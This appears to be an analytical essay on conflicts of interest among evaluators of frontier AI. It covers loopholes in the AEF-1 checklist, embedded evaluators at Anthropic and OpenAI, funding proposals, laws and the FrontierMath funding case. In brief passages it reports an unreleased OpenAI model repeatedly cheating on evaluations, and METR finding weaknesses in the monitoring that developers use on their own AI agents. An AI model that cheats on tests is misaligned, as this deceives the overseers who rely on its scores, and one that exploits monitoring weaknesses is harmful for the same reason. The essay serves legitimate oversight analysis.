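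### Loopholes in the checklist

The most detailed criticism is in Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which compares AEF-1 with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine and scientific publishing. In its hypothetical example, a brother and sister found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is testing the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

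The employment question is the easiest loophole to fix. It covers people who work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the evaluation, and so misses those who left a month earlier or are about to join. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Bak-Coleman found three cases that a rule of that kind would have covered:

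- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited in the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among others. The report's checklist doesn't mention his earlier job.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks and is listed as a contributor to the system card for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No", which was accurate.

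For the third case he links to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR seems to have volunteered the fact even though the checklist had no place for it. That speaks well of METR, but a standard should also work for evaluators that don't volunteer such facts.

The second loophole matters more for hacking tests, where competitors have much to gain from each other's scores. AEF-1 bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. OpenAI could in theory control an organisation that tests Anthropic's models without breaching the control clause, although any equity stake would have to be disclosed.

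One real arrangement comes close to this. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, a company part-owned by OpenAI's closest competitor is working inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI presumably knew about the investment and agreed anyway, and a small stake gives Anthropic little say. The risk is greater for OpenAI, whose secrets could be exposed, than for readers, but readers would still want to know about the investment.

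The forum's September letter closes part of this gap, perhaps by accident. It rules out evaluators that "frontier AI companies" own or govern, which covers competitors as well as the company under test. Musk's plan for competitors to test each other might require one developer to embed in another, and the letter's conditions would not allow that. They would probably still allow a minority stake such as Anthropic's in Goodfire.

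Two further objections concern pressures that a form can't do much about. One is that donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman's first post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces the board members, funders and former employers that many of the forum's members share. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, was previously OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. The other objection is that an evaluator who wants to be let in again has a reason to be polite. METR lists two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and one three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, all published between 20 October and 5 November 2026. An organisation with that much work at two companies can depend on them even if it receives no fee.

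These ties are grounds for disclosure, but none of them shows that a result was wrong. Some of METR's findings have been unfavorable to its hosts. It found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports its finding that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations.

### The embedded evaluators

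In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expressed general support. The promises followed a summer of security incidents and two trials of embedded evaluation, both described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were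 often unreliable.

Negotiations over the permanent arrangements centred on who controls publication. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then made some concessions to the evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

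METR has the top level of a three-level scheme that Anthropic is still developing:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | narrow investigations | needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | more information | no approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can dispute it publicly |
| Third (METR) | like an employee's | similar to the second level |

An evaluator at the first level doesn't have the editorial control that the forum's letter calls for. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is at that level. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. This is a reasonable way to build trust with a new partner, but it makes an evaluator's prospects depend on how Anthropic feels about the evaluator's first report.

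Anthropic's other partner is Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, whose work is to include model evaluations and adversarial testing. Anthropic announced the plan on 18 September, the day the forum published its letter asking companies to avoid evaluators that have other significant business with them. Accenture had announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to its corporate clients, which looks very much like the kind of business the forum meant. Reuters also reported talks between Anthropic and Hugging Face, which would be closer to a competitor than METR is because it hosts open-weight models that compete with Claude.

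Charnock and colleagues recommend terms much like METR's and add some. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. A developer that refused a request for information would have to tell the evaluator why. Serious problems would go to the board, and eventually to a government body if nobody fixed them. The paper also suggests a contractual cooling-off period, during which an evaluator may not take certain jobs, to protect the developer's trade secrets. That purpose calls for a ban on joining a competitor. Conflict-of-interest rules use cooling-off periods to protect the reader, which calls for a ban on joining the company just tested. A contract that the developer drafts is likely to contain only the first ban.

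Embedding evaluators will change little about hacking scores for now. Charnock and colleagues focus on how developers monitor and restrict the AI agents they use internally, and OpenAI's agreements cover behaviour and safeguards. But an evaluator with an employee's access could settle some questions that an outsider can't, such as whether Anthropic omitted any bad runs from the results it sent to ExploitBench, or how hard a company tried before reporting a low score.

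OpenAI has also issued guidance on third-party testing. According to a news digest, Spoiled Lunch's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the guidance covers how to assess capabilities, safeguards and the validity of results. These are mostly questions of method. Good methods limit how far a biased tester can distort a score, but they don't determine who should do the testing.

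### Taking the choice away from the developer

Under every arrangement so far, the developer picks its evaluators. This matters even if all of them are honest. Suppose five evaluators would each measure a model's success rate at 50% on average, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is ten points. (The figures are invented, but different harnesses and budgets can easily cause such a spread.) If extra precautions apply at 45%, an evaluator chosen at random would put the model below the line about 31% of the time. If the company could commission all five and use the lowest score, the chance would be

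1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%.

A company is unlikely to do this openly, but over several years it could learn which firm tends to report low scores and keep hiring that firm.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for friendly auditors. It would also make disclosure of financial relationships mandatory and require cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction. If long enough, those periods would catch all three of Bak-Coleman's employment cases. Because auditors depend on the companies that hire them, the paper calls for urgent work on other ways of paying them. It also proposes an accreditation programme and an official "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Database benchmarks have long had a modest version of this, with auditors certified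 by the TPC.

The paper also distinguishes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. A published level would have helped with Mythos Preview, when readers didn't know that outside testers and customers had used different versions.

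Many of the authors work for organisations that would do the auditing. Several, including Stosz, Foster and Chen, had helped write AEF-1 but wanted more than it requires, so AEF-1 is better understood as a minimum they could agree on than as their view of what would be enough.

In November Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, proposed that AI companies should not directly pay the independent verification organisations that evaluate them. These are licensed bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Companies would fund the checks, but a fund administrator would assign the evaluators and pay them for reaching agreed milestones, whatever they concluded. A written plan, agreed before the evaluation, would set the evaluators' access and payment, and someone other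 than the company would resolve disputes over access.

This is the strongest of the three proposals on conflicts of interest, because it removes both the company's choice of tester and the tester's hope of repeat business from that company. In hacking tests, however, an evaluator on a fixed payment would save money by running fewer attempts with fewer tokens, which would give it a financial reason to underestimate every model. To prevent this, the plan would have to specify the token budget, the harness and the number of attempts.

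Kalkar and colleagues also propose that each finding apply only to one version of a system in one setting, and that the system be reviewed again after an update. They want verification to cover the many organisations that only use AI, as well as its developers. The authors work for the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, Humane Intelligence and similar bodies, so they would presumably benefit from a larger market for evaluation.

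An earlier proposal for pooled funding, Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, suggested that frontier companies pay into a common fund and that the Frontier Model Forum get it started. This choice of administrator is a weakness because the Forum's members are the companies whose models would be tested. Pooling would stop any one company from rewarding its favourite evaluator, but the companies would still share an interest in lenient evaluators.

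### Too few people to exclude anyone

The usual objection to strict rules is that almost everyone who can test leading models has worked for, been paid by or applied to a company that makes them. METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, so a lifetime ban on former employees would have kept her out of METR. Business Standard reports that she told Business Insider METR was struggling to hire enough researchers.

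The shortage of qualified testers is probably worse in hacking than elsewhere, since a tester needs to know both security and AI. It also affects the scores, because testers who have never worked on a company's models are more likely to underestimate what those models can do. Excluding insiders would remove the bias from their conflict of interest but make it more likely that scores are too low.

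The EU's code of practice for developers explicitly excuses a company from using an outside evaluator if it searched early and could not find a qualified one. This helps small developers, but it also gives companies a reason not to search hard.

Evaluators can use disclosure and recusal to manage conflicts of interest without excluding experts. PNAS lets authors with recent ties publish if they disclose them. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with a relevant tie discuss a guideline but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Relevant ties include those to companies whose products compete with the one under discussion. Both practices sacrifice very little expertise. A cyber evaluator could copy them by letting a former OpenAI engineer help build the harness for an OpenAI model, while other people set the budget, judge disputed solutions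 and decide what to publish.

That answer is convincing for large teams but less so for small ones. If three people run a test and two have recent ties, recusal leaves one person to decide everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming a consortium when a single auditor lacks the expertise. Either would also make it easier to find someone without a tie.

### Laws and public pledges

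Governments have mostly required independence without defining it closely. The table lists the main measures, taken mainly from Kalkar and colleagues' survey of legislation.

| Measure | Force | What it provides | Who picks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (September 2026) | law | state designation for organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, by 2028 | nobody is obliged to use one |
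| California AB 1405 (September 2026) | law | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | not a duty to hire |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | law | yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, from 2028 | the developer |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | voluntary code under the AI Act | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" | the developer |
| White House accord (September 2026) | voluntary pledge | "an independent external auditor or evaluator" | the company |

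Illinois comes closest to requiring an outside check, but its audit covers whether a developer complies with the law's requirements, such as publishing a safety framework. A developer could pass without anyone outside the company measuring how well its model hacks. The EU code requires evaluations of the model itself for companies that sign it.

The quoted wording does not settle whether a competitor, or a supplier that earns most of its income from the company under test, could serve as the evaluator. California's SB 813 leaves the most room to settle this later, because the state's Government Operations Agency must decide what counts as evidence of independence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the auditor bills, said evaluators can have a conflict of interest when they sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’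 are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and what counts as an adequate audit.

An Ohio bill, HB 628, which legislators introduced in December 2025, addresses independence more directly. It would offer a voluntary licence to organisations that can show independence from the AI industry. Taken literally, that requirement would exclude competing developers and possibly firms like Irregular.

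Two federal proposals would put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing evaluators. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, licensed evaluators would assess large developers every six months. A discussion draft from June would give most of the licensing to CAISI. Federal licensing could keep a company from choosing a friendly evaluator, but evaluators would then need approval from an office with a national interest in the results.

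The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators need to be, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the workshop's report. The White House accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed, leaves those requirements to the companies. Without uniform rules, evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic" and potential conflicts of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

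### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing and protection for AI systems, started its Frontier Hazard Tracker in late 2026. It pays for the tracker itself, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, funding from a developer. But Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who co-founded Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, he sat on the board of its non-profit foundation, led the safety committee that can hold back a release, and could attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

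AEF-1's control clause would probably not cover this tie, because it concerns whether OpenAI controls Gray Swan, and here a Gray Swan co-founder sits on OpenAI's board. The employment question might not cover it either. A board member doesn't obviously "work for" the company, and a co-founder who takes no part in the tracker isn't obviously evaluation staff, so a Gray Swan employee who read the question literally could answer "No" in good faith. Only the general duty to disclose relevant conflicts clearly covers the tie, and it should, because readers who compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's would want to know about it.

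If Kolter has since given up his OpenAI posts, the checklist would not cover the tie. Under a 48-month rule like PNAS's, the tie would count until at least October 2029. Self-funding also doesn't remove Gray Swan's commercial interest, since a tracker that shows serious hazards is good publicity for a company that sells protection. The simplest remedy would be for the tracker's pages to state Kolter's past and present roles at OpenAI and whether he has any say in the scoring.

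### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath tests mathematics, not hacking, but it is the best-known case of a developer funding a benchmark without the public knowing. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved at most 2%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper only after this announcement. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they had not known about the support.

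Epoch said in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the questions and solutions, apart from a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would hold back. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. He also said the contract had restricted disclosure until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with its contributors.

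Epoch's later practice is better because the funding and OpenAI's access are now public, and because Epoch holds back some solutions, so it can check whether OpenAI's models do suspiciously well on the problems whose answers OpenAI has. Epoch also runs models on FrontierMath itself. When it tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. Both the model and the set of problems had changed since OpenAI's announcement, so the gap between the two scores doesn't prove contamination, but it does show why readers shouldn't treat a sponsor's own score as definitive.

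FrontierMath's launch predated AEF-1 but would have failed its disclosure condition, because a contract kept the main conflict hidden. Today, FrontierMath would probably meet the standard if it were used to test an OpenAI model, provided Epoch repeated the disclosure with the result and OpenAI's funding didn't amount to control.

A test of a Claude model on the same problems is a harder case. The company under test would be Anthropic, and OpenAI, a direct competitor, would have paid for the benchmark, owned it and seen most of the answers. AEF-1's control clause would not apply, because it covers only the company under test. The equity question wouldn't apply either, because OpenAI bought problems, not shares. Epoch would still have to mention the tie under the general duty to disclose. In Epoch's work on hacking, at least, the money doesn't seem to have biased the results towards OpenAI,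 since Epoch put Anthropic's Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5.
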